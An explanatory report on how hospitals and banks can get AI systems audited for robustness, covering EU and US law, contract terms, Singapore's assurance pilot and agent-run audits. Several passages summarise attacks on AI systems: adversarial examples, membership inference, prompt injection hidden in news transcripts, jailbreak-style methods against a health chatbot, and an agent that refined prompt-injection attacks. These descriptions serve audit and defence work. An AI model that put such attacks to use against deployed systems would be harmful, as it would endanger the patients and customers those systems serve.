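Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and credit-scoring systems. It requires them to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

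The article sets no pass mark and no limit on how far an attacker may change an input, so the hospital could not use it to decide whether 85% accuracy under changes of four grey levels is enough. Its sentence on resisting attacks covers only attacks by "unauthorised third parties", so a backdoor that the provider planted in its own model would seem to fall outside it.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The law presumes that a provider complies if it follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially published for this purpose. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026 and covers providers' quality management. The others are still in development, so no harmonised standard yet specifies which attacks a provider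 should run.

Article 13 of the Act may be more useful to buyers, because it requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. The hospital would then have a written figure that an auditor could check.

No provider has to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Annex III also lists triage systems for emergency patients, so an X-ray model in an emergency department could fall into both categories, and the amended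 text does not state which date would then apply.

Even in 2028, the rules may not cover the hospital's model. If the provider sells the first copy before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This could give a provider a reason to leave a weak old model unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may help some public hospitals.

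The duty could also shrink before it takes effect. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where product laws already give equal protection, and it may limit Article 15 for those products. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), made that December, would move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the rules do not apply directly. The 2026 amendments moved machinery there, but not medical devices.

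Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe and colleagues note. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a specialist X-ray firm with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000.

### Which systems an outsider must check

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products before sale. The regulation requires developers to verify their software and protect it against unauthorised access, but it does not mention adversarial examples, so the hospital's triage model could be approved without anyone having attacked it.

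When the AI Act's rules start to apply, the notified body will check compliance with Article 15 as part of the same assessment. Bodies already approved for medical devices may do this if an authority has assessed their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Notified bodies will mostly read documents. *Annex VII*, on the European Commission's website, describes an examination of the provider's quality-management system and technical documentation. The notified body may also ask for further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, after a reasoned request, it can get access to the trained model and its parameters. This legal right to white-box access belongs to the notified body, and the hospital gets neither the access nor a right to see the results.

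Mercolli and colleagues, who work in a hospital department, would like users to see the risk evaluations behind European and American device approvals. Without those evaluations, a hospital knows that somebody approved the product but not which failures they considered.

The bank's fraud model is outside the high-risk rules. Slides from the Bank of Finland list credit scoring as high-risk, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. According to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, the Commission's draft guidelines apply this exception to a system with several uses if fraud detection is its main intended purpose. The Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026.

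If the bank also buys a credit-scoring model, Article 15 will apply to the model from December 2027, but no outsider will have to check it. *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets providers assess their own systems for every use listed in Annex III except biometrics.

The EU AI Act gives organisations that use an AI system, which it calls deployers, duties but few rights. *Article 26*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that they must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and, if risks arise, report them and suspend its use. The Act does not require deployers to test robustness, and it gives them no right to inspect the model.

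If the bank began using its fraud score to decide loan applications, it would be putting the system to a high-risk purpose and would become the provider under the Act. The amended Article 25 would then oblige the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The bank would have to take on all of a provider's legal duties to get this access, so the route is not worthwhile.

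### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that triages chest X-rays as a medical device, and the manufacturer needs FDA clearance before selling it. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity duties for manufacturers that have applied since 29 March 2023 to sell devices that can connect to the internet. A manufacturer must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide security updates, list the device's software components, and have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

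The statute does not mention attacks on a model's inputs. FDA guidance on device cybersecurity recommends threat modelling and penetration tests. It also recommends that manufacturers report how independent the testers were, but the testers may be the manufacturer's own staff. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning, model theft and model evasion (another term for adversarial examples) among the threats a manufacturer should consider. Guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it may face more questions from FDA reviewers.

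FDA reviewers provide the outside check, mainly by examining what the manufacturer sends them. The hospital can usually read a public summary of the clearance, which may report the model's accuracy. It has no right to see the security file, and these rules give it no right to test the device itself. The letter-summarising assistant may have had no FDA review, because much administrative and record-keeping software does not count as a medical device.

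### A European bank's right to inspect

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks since 17 January 2025 and covers the digital services they buy, whether or not these use AI. DORA sets no robustness test for a fraud model and does not require the provider to have an outsider test it. It does give the bank a strong answer to the third question, about inspection.

The strongest rights apply when a service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, its services or its ability to meet its legal obligations. The contract for such a service must give the bank, or an auditor it appoints, unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, and the provider must cooperate. DORA makes the bank responsible for securing these rights, so a bank that signs without them breaks the law. This helps a small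 bank in negotiations, because the provider knows that no EU bank can lawfully drop the clause.

The bank decides how to classify the fraud service, though its supervisor may disagree. The bank has a good case for calling the service critical, since EU payment rules require banks to monitor transactions for fraud and a failed model could let thefts through all day. If the bank classifies the service as less important, DORA still requires a written contract with certain basic terms, but not the full audit right.

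It is less clear what "unrestricted" access means for a machine-learning model. The legislators were thinking of data centres, security controls and records, and DORA does not mention weights or gradients. A provider could argue that an auditor's right to inspect its security does not include running projected gradient descent on its model. The law also lets the parties agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. The contract should therefore name the tests the bank wants.

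A 2024 EU regulation that supplements DORA lets banks that share a provider audit and test it together, using their own staff or an appointed third party. DORA itself also lets banks pool the advanced penetration tests that supervisors require of some of them. Each bank remains responsible for its own risks and must not rely indefinitely on certificates or on reports that the provider supplies.

Buyers could make an audit affordable by sharing its cost. On the invented figures used earlier, an audit was worth $40,000 to the bank. A $120,000 audit would be too expensive for that bank alone, but ten banks could share it for $12,000 each. The shared part would cover only the fraud score, so each bank would still have to check which attacks get past both the score and its own blocking rules.

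### Guidance for American banks

For 15 years, American banks managed their models under a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the two other federal bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

Under the guidance, the bank should manage the risk even if the vendor withholds its code, data or methods. Sound practice is to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its outputs against actual outcomes. The bank's staff or an outside party can validate the model. None of these practices requires testing the model against attacks.

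The text also excludes generative AI and simple rule-based software, both of which the bank would want audited. It covers the fraud score, for example, but not the bank's rule against four purchases in ten minutes.

A bank cannot use the guidance to compel a vendor. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and many regional banks are smaller than that. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) repeats the threshold and cites an earlier bulletin under which community banks need not validate their models every year. It also announces a planned request for information on how banks use AI.

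In June 2023 the same three agencies issued guidance on suppliers in general. It suggests that banks negotiate a right to audit, a right to require fixes and notice of significant changes, and it recognises that banks with the same supplier may work together. A bank can cite the guidance in a negotiation to show that its supervisors regard such terms as normal, but the provider can still refuse them.

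### What each buyer can demand today

Two general EU laws fill some of the gaps. Under the first, the General Data Protection Regulation, a provider that processes personal data on a buyer's behalf must agree by contract to let the buyer or its auditor inspect how it meets its data-protection duties. The bank could use this right to ask how the provider protects payment records, and perhaps whether the model leaks them, but would have more trouble using it to find out whether a thief can lower a fraud score. A hospital whose installed model sends nothing back to the provider may not have this right.

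The second is a 2009 directive on computer programs, which lets a lawful user study and test how a program works while running it and cancels contract terms that forbid this. The hospital could cite it when sending altered X-rays through its own server. But the directive protects people who want to learn the ideas behind a program, and it is unsettled whether a model's weights count as a program. The directive does little for the bank, which has no copy to run.

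| Demand | Hospital in the EU | Hospital in the US | Bank in the EU | Bank in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check before sale | Notified body | FDA | None | None |
| Provider's attack-test results | By contract | By contract | Through its audit right | By contract |
| Permission to attack the model | Arguable, on its own server | By contract | Arguable under its audit right | By contract |
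| Use of the weights | By contract | By contract | Unsettled | By contract |
| Notice of every update | By contract | By contract | Only if it could materially affect the service | By contract |

The EU bank's entries assume that the fraud service supports a critical or important function.

A buyer can be liable for a failure even if it had no right to test for it. In PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), the American health lawyer Alaap Shah explains that existing laws apply to AI even though legislators did not write them for it. The article gives the example of a clinical tool that influences a doctor's decision and later becomes relevant in a malpractice case. A hospital would probably be easier to defend if it had asked for a right to test the tool and could show what it did with the answer.

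### Terms to write into the contract

The terms below are a starting point for a lawyer, in plain words. The numbers are illustrative and fit the two invented buyers.

| Term | Hospital | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness claim | Version 4.2 keeps at least 85% of urgent X-rays marked urgent when an attacker who has the weights changes each pixel by up to four grey levels. | With the bank's rules as both sides have recorded them, the service blocks at least 95% of last year's confirmed frauds after 50 altered attempts at each. |
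| Permission to test | The hospital's auditor may try to make the installed model fail, and may train a substitute for this purpose. The auditor deletes the substitute within 30 days of reporting. | The bank's auditor may send 300,000 test payments a year, free of charge, to a separate copy of the live model. |
| Access | Once a year, the auditor may run attacks on the weights in an enclave or on an isolated computer. The provider explains its defences in writing. | The same, and the provider proves that 300 randomly chosen live answers came from the audited version. |
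| Version notice | The provider gives 30 days' notice of each version, with its number, its fingerprint and a list of changes. | The provider gives 14 days' notice, or same-day notice of an emergency fix, and keeps the old version available for 30 days. |
| Remedy deadlines | The provider proposes a temporary safeguard within 5 working days and supplies a corrected version within 180 days. | The provider supplies a temporary safeguard within 2 days and a corrected version within 60 days. |
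| Sharing of results | The hospital may show the full report to regulators at once. It may give other customers the overall result after 90 days, and details of an attack after the provider has fixed the fault. | The same. |

The permission clause should state that it overrides the rest of the agreement, including the provider's standard terms. The provider should also promise to obtain consent from any cloud company whose computers it rents. The bank's allowance of 300,000 payments covers 50 attempts at each of 1,000 frauds, and leaves enough to try all 240,000 combinations for one more fraud.

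The bank's robustness claim depends on rules that the provider does not control. If the bank later relaxes one of them, the provider can fairly say that its promise no longer applies. The two sides should therefore attach the rules to the contract, or agree on a separate pass mark for the score alone.

Deadlines for fixing a model have to allow time for regulatory review. A retrained triage model may need a new FDA submission, unless the agency has already authorised a plan for that kind of change, and in the EU the notified body may have to review it, so a promise to fix the model in two weeks would be worth little. In the meantime, a radiologist could read every image the model marks as routine, within two hours of its being marked, and the contract could make the provider pay for the extra work. If the provider misses the final deadline, the hospital should be able to end the contract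 without penalty and recover prepaid fees.

The buyer also needs a contract with the auditor. A hospital that gives patients' X-rays to an outside auditor must comply with data-protection law, which in the US usually means a written agreement under the health-privacy law HIPAA. The contract should also require the auditor to report any serious weakness to the provider promptly, since other hospitals may be running the same version.

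A small hospital will not get every term it asks for. It should first give up its demand for access to the weights, because a successful black-box attack already proves a fault. It should keep permission to test, because otherwise it may be unable to use what its auditor finds, and notice of new versions, so that it knows which version a finding concerns. The bank should also insist on the two-day safeguard, since thieves will keep using an attack for as long as it works.

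Providers will probably resist the clause on sharing audit results most, because they would rather settle a fault with one customer than have many others learn of it. Hospitals have no equivalent of DORA's pooled audits, so they need this clause to use one another's results. If several hospitals put the same wording in their contracts, they can arrange a shared audit, and the provider has to give auditors access to its model only once.

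## Proposals and trials: who audits, who pays and what has been tried

A contract can give a buyer's auditor permission to test, but a small hospital still has to find and pay a competent one. Researchers, regulators and industry bodies have proposed several ways to arrange this, and have tried a few. The schemes differ mainly in who chooses the auditor, who pays, how much access the auditor gets and who sees the result.

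### Proposals for outside audits

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) set much of the agenda for third-party AI audits. It argued that outsiders could rarely check AI companies' claims about their systems, and that a third-party auditor could examine confidential material without publishing it. The paper did not settle who should pay, but recommended a task force to study how to conduct and fund such audits.

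In 2022, Raji and colleagues studied industries that already had audits and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold AI companies to account, and that much depends on how the surrounding institutions work. For instance, a company that hires its own auditor can drop one that finds too many problems.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), focuses on access and depth. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of a system at level 1 to continuous verification that can withstand deception at level 4. Such labels would help buyers, because a provider could otherwise use the word "audited" for either two weeks of reading documents or a year of checking every version. But AVERI was mainly considering developers of the most capable general models, and a firm with 15 staff that sells one X-ray classifier could hardly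 support the upper levels.

A high level of assurance also requires audit methods that work. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) proposed keeping track of these methods with a certification readiness matrix. The paper followed a workshop organised by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the TÜV association of inspection companies and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI. The matrix has rows for the phases of an AI system's life and its surroundings, and columns for seven qualities, including security against attacks and robustness to natural variation. Each cell gets a score from 0 (nobody can audit this yet) to 10 (fully auditable).

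Berghoff and colleagues filled in the matrix from ten workshop talks, using the highest score that any talk supported. Traceability and risk management scored highest, because ordinary audits already cover them. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work. They call the scores rough estimates based on experience and intuition, and the scores are more than four years old. Using the highest score also makes the results optimistic, since a method that works for a car's camera may not work for payment records. Even so, the pattern helps explain why accreditation schemes so often check paperwork.

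People can report flaws without being appointed as auditors. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) propose standard reports for flaws in general-purpose AI, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a way to send each report to every company affected. Sharing reports would also help with medical-imaging models, because an alteration that causes one model to misclassify an X-ray may have the same effect on another. However, volunteers choose what to examine, and none may ever choose a triage model used by 30 district hospitals. A year without reports would therefore not be evidence that the model is safe.

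### Singapore's pilot

Singapore has published an unusually detailed record of outside testing. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 16 specialist testing firms worked with 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions.

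Every application had to use at least one large language model or multimodal model (one that also handles images or sound), and had to be live or intended for live use. The tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the application. It had to run technical tests on the whole application, not just the underlying model, and reviews of process did not count. The district hospital's letter-summarising assistant would have qualified, but its X-ray classifier and the bank's fraud score probably would not.

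Some participants found their own partners and the foundation matched others. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. This probably made banks easier to recruit, but it also means that nobody outside each pair knows how many applications failed.

Testers used adversarial red-teaming on seven of the 17 applications. The case studies from health care and finance show how much the tests differed:

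| Application | What the tester examined | Deliberate attacks | Test material | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital: summaries of bowel examinations | Eight facts and a recommendation per patient | None | About 100 reports | About 30 hours for both sides |
| Standard Chartered: draft emails to wealthy clients | Accuracy, consistency, internal rules | None; unusual cases only | 20 invented customers, plus further samples | Bank 100 hours, tester 520 |
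| UOB: chatbot for bank staff | Accuracy, consistency, completeness | None | Questions on 10 public documents | Bank 80 hours, tester 520 |
| Synapxe: public health chatbot | Safety and resistance to manipulation | 14 methods | About 500 ordinary and 700 adversarial cases | About 4 weeks |
| Tookitaki: assistant for money-laundering investigators | Accuracy and misuse by staff | Requests that break policy | 400 summaries and 300 questions | Provider 30 hours, tester 120 |

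Changi General Hospital's application reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, extracts facts such as the number of polyps, and recommends when the patient should return. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) explains how the testing firm SoftServe compared the application's output with answers from medical experts. Testing only the recommendation would have missed some errors, since it was sometimes right even when one of the facts was wrong, because another fact led to the same recommendation.

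SoftServe also developed the evaluation method jointly with the hospital and suggested changes to the system. This helped the hospital, but an auditor that advises on a design may later have to judge its own advice. The sample was also small. Even if all 100 reports had been correct, the hospital could have been 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 3%.

The two bank case studies use "robustness" to mean consistent output rather than resistance to attack. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025), the accounting firm PwC had Standard Chartered's tool write several emails from the same data and measured how similar they were. The AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) describes a similar test at UOB, where PwC checked whether repeated questions got the same answer. Such a test would not detect an error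 that the tool repeats every time, such as a letter-summarising assistant always leaving out the same allergy.

Testers had limited access at both banks. Standard Chartered ran the email tool in its own environment and passed the output to PwC, so PwC had to trust that the output was complete and unaltered. UOB withheld its real prompts and used a mock-up of the chatbot to protect confidential information and avoid disrupting other services on the same system. The AI Verify Foundation acknowledges that the results are therefore only a proxy for how the real chatbot performs. At Standard Chartered, risk reviews and contract negotiations also took considerable time before testing could start.

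### The tests that included attacks

Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency, runs a chatbot that answers the public's health questions. The AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) lists 14 attack methods that the testing firm AIDX used on the chatbot, including misspelled requests, encoded instructions and attempts to change its goal. AIDX also used an AI agent that rewrote its prompts after each reply, as a persistent human attacker would. The computing bill was about $221, so almost all the expense was people's time.

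AIDX scored each kind of response from 1, for full compliance with a harmful request, to 5, for a refusal that steers the user towards something safe, and then calculated a weighted average. The AI Verify Foundation warns that a score of 4.9 could hide critical risks. For example, if 17 of 700 cases scored 1 and the rest scored 5, the simple average would still be 4.9. The hospital should therefore ask for the list of failures as well as the average.

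The same difficulty arose in another AIDX test, of a customer-service chatbot for public agencies. The AI Verify Foundation's case study (2025) reports that an attack success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 8% of attacks succeed against the hospital's assistant, the hospital cannot tell whether that is good without knowing how a rival product does on the same attacks.

Of the five cases, Tookitaki's is the closest to an audit that a provider arranges for its customers, because the company sells anti-money-laundering software to banks. The AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes how the testing firm Resaro checked whether a bank's employees could misuse Tookitaki's assistant. Resaro asked the assistant for other customers' personal data and for tips on closing alerts automatically. It also corrupted 100 records with errors such as negative ages and misspelled names.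 The direct computing costs were about 290 Singapore dollars. But the test ran in Tookitaki's environment on invented data, so a bank would still have to check the assistant with its own settings and records.

### Lessons from the pilot

Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or creating suitable test data, and five were limited by confidentiality, privacy or security. Most testers used only a few hundred cases because they had spent much of the available time deciding what to test. The AI Verify Foundation also recommends looking inside an application as well as at its output. The testing firm Advai improved its attacks on a scam-checking service by learning how the service passed information from one step to the next.

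Testers can easily overstate what a sample proves. In a guest article in the main report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. That many independent prompts would catch it only about 63% of the time, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. A hospital with no statistician could easily accept the 10,000 figure.

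The pilot also gives a rough idea of what audits cost. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours. Assuming a rate of $150 an hour, that is $7,500 to $15,000. The tester's 520 hours at each of the two banks would cost $78,000 per bank, and those tests included no attacks. On the invented figures used earlier, an audit was worth $40,000 to the regional bank and $2,500 to the district hospital. The bank could therefore justify paying for many of these tests, but the hospital could not justify paying for any of them alone, even the 30-hour test at Changi, which would cost $4,500.

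### The sandbox and accredited testers

The pilot became an ongoing programme on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The foundation introduces applicants to testers, and the two sides then negotiate. They have three months to finish the tests and write a case study, according to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* web page. The results stay confidential unless a participant asks to share them and the regulator agrees.

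According to the AI Verify Foundation's slides for applicants, also titled *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, testers may charge, especially if they have already done one test for free. IMDA and the foundation were working towards paying part of the fee, on conditions that included testing in Singapore. Regulators can observe unless participants refuse, and nobody certifies the application.

The sandbox is open to some older image, video and voice systems, so the hospital's X-ray model might now be eligible, but the bank's fraud score still would not be. Each application must also add something new to the foundation's knowledge, so the programme could reject a second hospital with the same problem as the first. This requirement makes sense for a research programme, but it means a hospital cannot rely on the sandbox for routine audits.

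The AI Verify Foundation presented case studies from 13 more pairs at an event in May 2026, according to its *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). One sandbox test is relevant to the hospital's referral letters. The foundation's *AGILTrust* describes a media-analysis product from the engineering company ST Engineering that reads news and predicts how people will react to it. AIDX hid instructions in news transcripts, using ten attack methods, and checked whether the product followed them. It ran the test with two safety filters to see which worked better.

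AIDX had only black-box access, so when the product refused to answer or returned an empty analysis, AIDX could not always tell whether the cause was the model, the surrounding software or the filter. The work took AIDX 29 days and ST Engineering 18 days. At eight hours a day and $150 an hour, AIDX's share would cost about $35,000.

Singapore has since introduced a scheme to accredit firms that test AI systems. A minister announced it on 18 May 2026, according to the EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA unveiled the scheme on 14 October, along with a guide to testing AI agents. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check a firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity. Firms pay no fee, and accreditation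 lasts 12 months.

This would help the hospital find a tester for its letter-summarising assistant, but it is less useful for the X-ray model because the programme is for firms that test generative AI. A firm could be very good at tricking chatbots without ever having run projected gradient descent on an image. The AI Verify Foundation also states that accreditation does not guarantee a tested system is safe, and that a test does not cover later updates. The buyer must still decide what risk to accept.

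The Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, says firms that join its AI Live Testing service get help from its own staff and from Advai, its technical partner. A small bank would therefore not have to work out which testers are competent. But it might hesitate to reveal a weakness to its supervisor, and the service is meant to support firms that are developing and deploying AI, not to give customers an independent verdict.

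### What health-care accreditation checks

Health care has its own accreditors, and hospitals are used to them. URAC, an American non-profit, launched an accreditation programme for health-care AI in 2025, with separate tracks for developers and users. The same year, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, incident reporting, bias and staff training.

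These programmes review how hospitals manage AI. A reviewer may ask whether the hospital has an AI committee, whether it monitors its models and whether staff know how to report an error. Reviewers do not test the models themselves, for example by altering an X-ray to see how the output changes. The questions are still useful because many independent hospitals do not even check their models' accuracy. An accreditor could also ask to see a recent robustness audit for each high-risk model, without having to employ anyone who can attack a model.

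HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) gives an example of what a review of process can miss. In autumn 2025, a HiddenLayer researcher noticed a doctor using an AI assistant to write notes during an appointment. The assistant was marketed as secure and fully compliant. Within two hours of looking into it, HiddenLayer's team had found a severe series of weaknesses that combined hidden prompt injection with a vulnerable PDF-generation service. Anyone who relied on the assistant's certificates would not have known about these weaknesses. However, HiddenLayer sells AI security and profits from such stories, and one case does not show how common the problem is.

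Britain's AI Airlock, run by the medical-device regulator, includes technical tests. In one type of trial, clinicians used a product in its normal setting, such as a hospital, with anonymised patient data, and nobody used its output to treat patients. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes checks of accuracy, helpfulness, safety and reliability in standard use. This is a good way to test whether a triage model works with a hospital's own scanner, but an attacker would look for inputs that never come up in standard use.

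### Who pays the auditor

In most of these schemes, the organisation under test chooses the tester or pays for it. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The state already required such plants to have their emissions audited annually, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

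The researchers randomly chose which plants would stay under the old rules and which would move to new ones. Under the new rules, each plant was randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

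The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment or central payment and how much from the repeated measurements. A robustness audit is also harder to check than a reading of a chimney's emissions, because an auditor who wants to please a provider can run a weak attack and report the result truthfully, without having to invent a figure or tamper with a measurement.

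The checks could still work for AI audits. Suppose an auditor reports that 870 of 1,000 X-rays withstood attack. A second team attacks 100 of those 870, chosen at random, and breaks 20. The true robust accuracy is then probably no more than about 700 in 1,000, and the buyers know that the first audit overstated the model's robustness. The second team needs to attack only a tenth as many images as the first. The first auditor also has a reason to try harder if it knows that someone may check its work.

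Medical devices in Europe still follow the old Gujarat model in one respect, because the manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body. Here is how some of the arrangements compare:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's sandbox | The organisation under test, from firms the foundation introduces | The organisation under test, perhaps with a subsidy; some testers work free | Whatever the two sides agree | The two sides; the public sees only the methods |
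| EU notified body | The provider | The provider | Mainly documents; the model as a last resort | The provider and the authorities |
| Flaw disclosure | Volunteers choose themselves | Nobody, or the provider through rewards | What any user has | The provider first, then others affected |
| Gujarat's new rules | Random assignment | A central fund | Visits to the plant | The plant and the regulator |
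| An auditor hired by the buyer | The buyer | The buyer | What the contract allows | The buyer, and others if the contract permits |

If the district hospital hires the auditor, the auditor has little reason to please the provider but may have reason to please the hospital, which might prefer not to learn that a model it has used for two years is unsafe. A more common problem will be that the hospital cannot afford an audit.

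### Sharing the cost

EU financial rules already let banks that share a provider audit it together, and hospitals could do the same by contract. If 100 hospitals use the same X-ray model and split the cost of a $60,000 audit, each pays $600 for something worth $2,500 to it. But if the hospitals that pay share the results freely, each hospital does better by letting the others pay. With fewer than 24 members, each hospital's share would exceed $2,500 and hospitals would leave the group.

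An existing body could pay for the audit from its members' fees. Most American hospitals buy supplies through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate prices for many hospitals at once. Such an organisation could refuse to list a triage model without a recent audit. However, these organisations get much of their income from fees that suppliers pay on sales, so one that rejected a popular model would lose income.

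Alternatively, the provider could pay $60,000 into a fund and add $600 to each hospital's price, so that no hospital could wait for the others to pay. To avoid the problem that Duflo and colleagues found, a hospital association would choose the auditor, preferably at random from a list of qualified firms. All 100 hospitals would receive the result. If only two firms can do the work, random choice won't help much, because each will expect to audit the same provider again soon.

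If the auditor in a shared audit misses a fault, all 100 hospitals will rely on the same mistaken report. The group could spend part of its money on a second team that repeats some of the attacks.

### AI agents as auditors

Almost all the cost of the Singapore tests was labour, so AI agents could make such tests cheaper by doing some of the work. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave agents patient data, a written audit specification and a model that predicts either breast cancer or deaths in intensive care. Each agent had to write the code, run four tests, combine the results into a score out of 100 and produce a report, in at most 40 steps and without human help.

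The six audit tasks paired each of two sets of patient data with each of three types of model. Three AI models each attempted every task three times, for a total of 54 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 18 of its runs, at a total cost of $12. GPT-4.1 also succeeded in all 18, for $8, or about 44 cents per audit. GPT-4o succeeded in 11 of 18 and cost $27. Its failures included stopping before writing the report and getting the final sum wrong.

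The four tests were as follows:

| Test | Share of the score | What the agent does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | 35% | Trains a simple substitute, moves each record one step along its gradient, and measures how much worse the target ranks patients | Training data and the target's scores |
| Membership inference | 25% | Trains four similar models and learns from them to guess which records the target was trained on | Training data and records outside it |
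| Calibration | 20% | Checks whether, for example, about 70% of patients given a 70% risk of death do die | Scores and outcomes |
| Distance to the boundary | 20% | Moves 50 records step by step towards a record of the opposite class until the answer changes | Records and the target's answers |

An agent got full marks if its total was within 5 points of Eniolade's computed reference answer and each part was within 0.10. Full marks show that the agent followed the instructions correctly, but weak instructions will still produce a weak audit. The attack on inputs takes only one step, whereas projected gradient descent often takes 20 or more. Two of the target models in each set are collections of decision trees, and the gradient used to attack them comes from a much simpler substitute model. Eniolade acknowledges that the strengthened tree models may have got a perfect score on this test because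 they resisted the attack, or because the substitute pointed it in useless directions.

A model that fails under attack can also get a combined score high enough for approval. One breast-cancer model ranked patients almost perfectly on unaltered data, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The attack reduced that by 0.479, to little better than guessing, but the model still received 0.521 out of 1 for this test. With its good results on membership inference and boundary distance, its combined score was 71.21 out of 100, which counts as "conditional" approval. A bank or hospital should set a separate pass mark for each kind of attack, so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another.

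The bank could not run all of this audit on its hosted fraud score, because it has neither the model file nor the provider's training data. It could do the calibration test with its own past payments. The boundary test would take at most 5,000 queries, or $50 at one cent each, though the agent would need instructions not to change fields that a thief cannot control. To create the altered inputs, the bank could train a substitute model on the scores it has received, if the contract allows. The membership test would need the provider's help.

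AI agents have been much less successful at attacking defences when nobody tells them how. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI models can break published defences against adversarial examples, starting from the researchers' own code. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises, but only 13% of the real ones, whose code was much messier. A different model broke 21% of the real ones. These results are from early 2025, and today's agents are far more capable, so the figures are a poor guide to what an agent could do for the hospital now.

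More recent work supports that view, at least for language models. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent based on Claude Code started from existing attack programs and improved them through repeated experiments. The resulting attacks succeeded every time against a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 56% for the best earlier method. The agent developed its attacks with full access to the weights of other models, which a provider may be unwilling to give. But it found better attacks than those it had been given, which the agents in Eniolade's study did not have to do.

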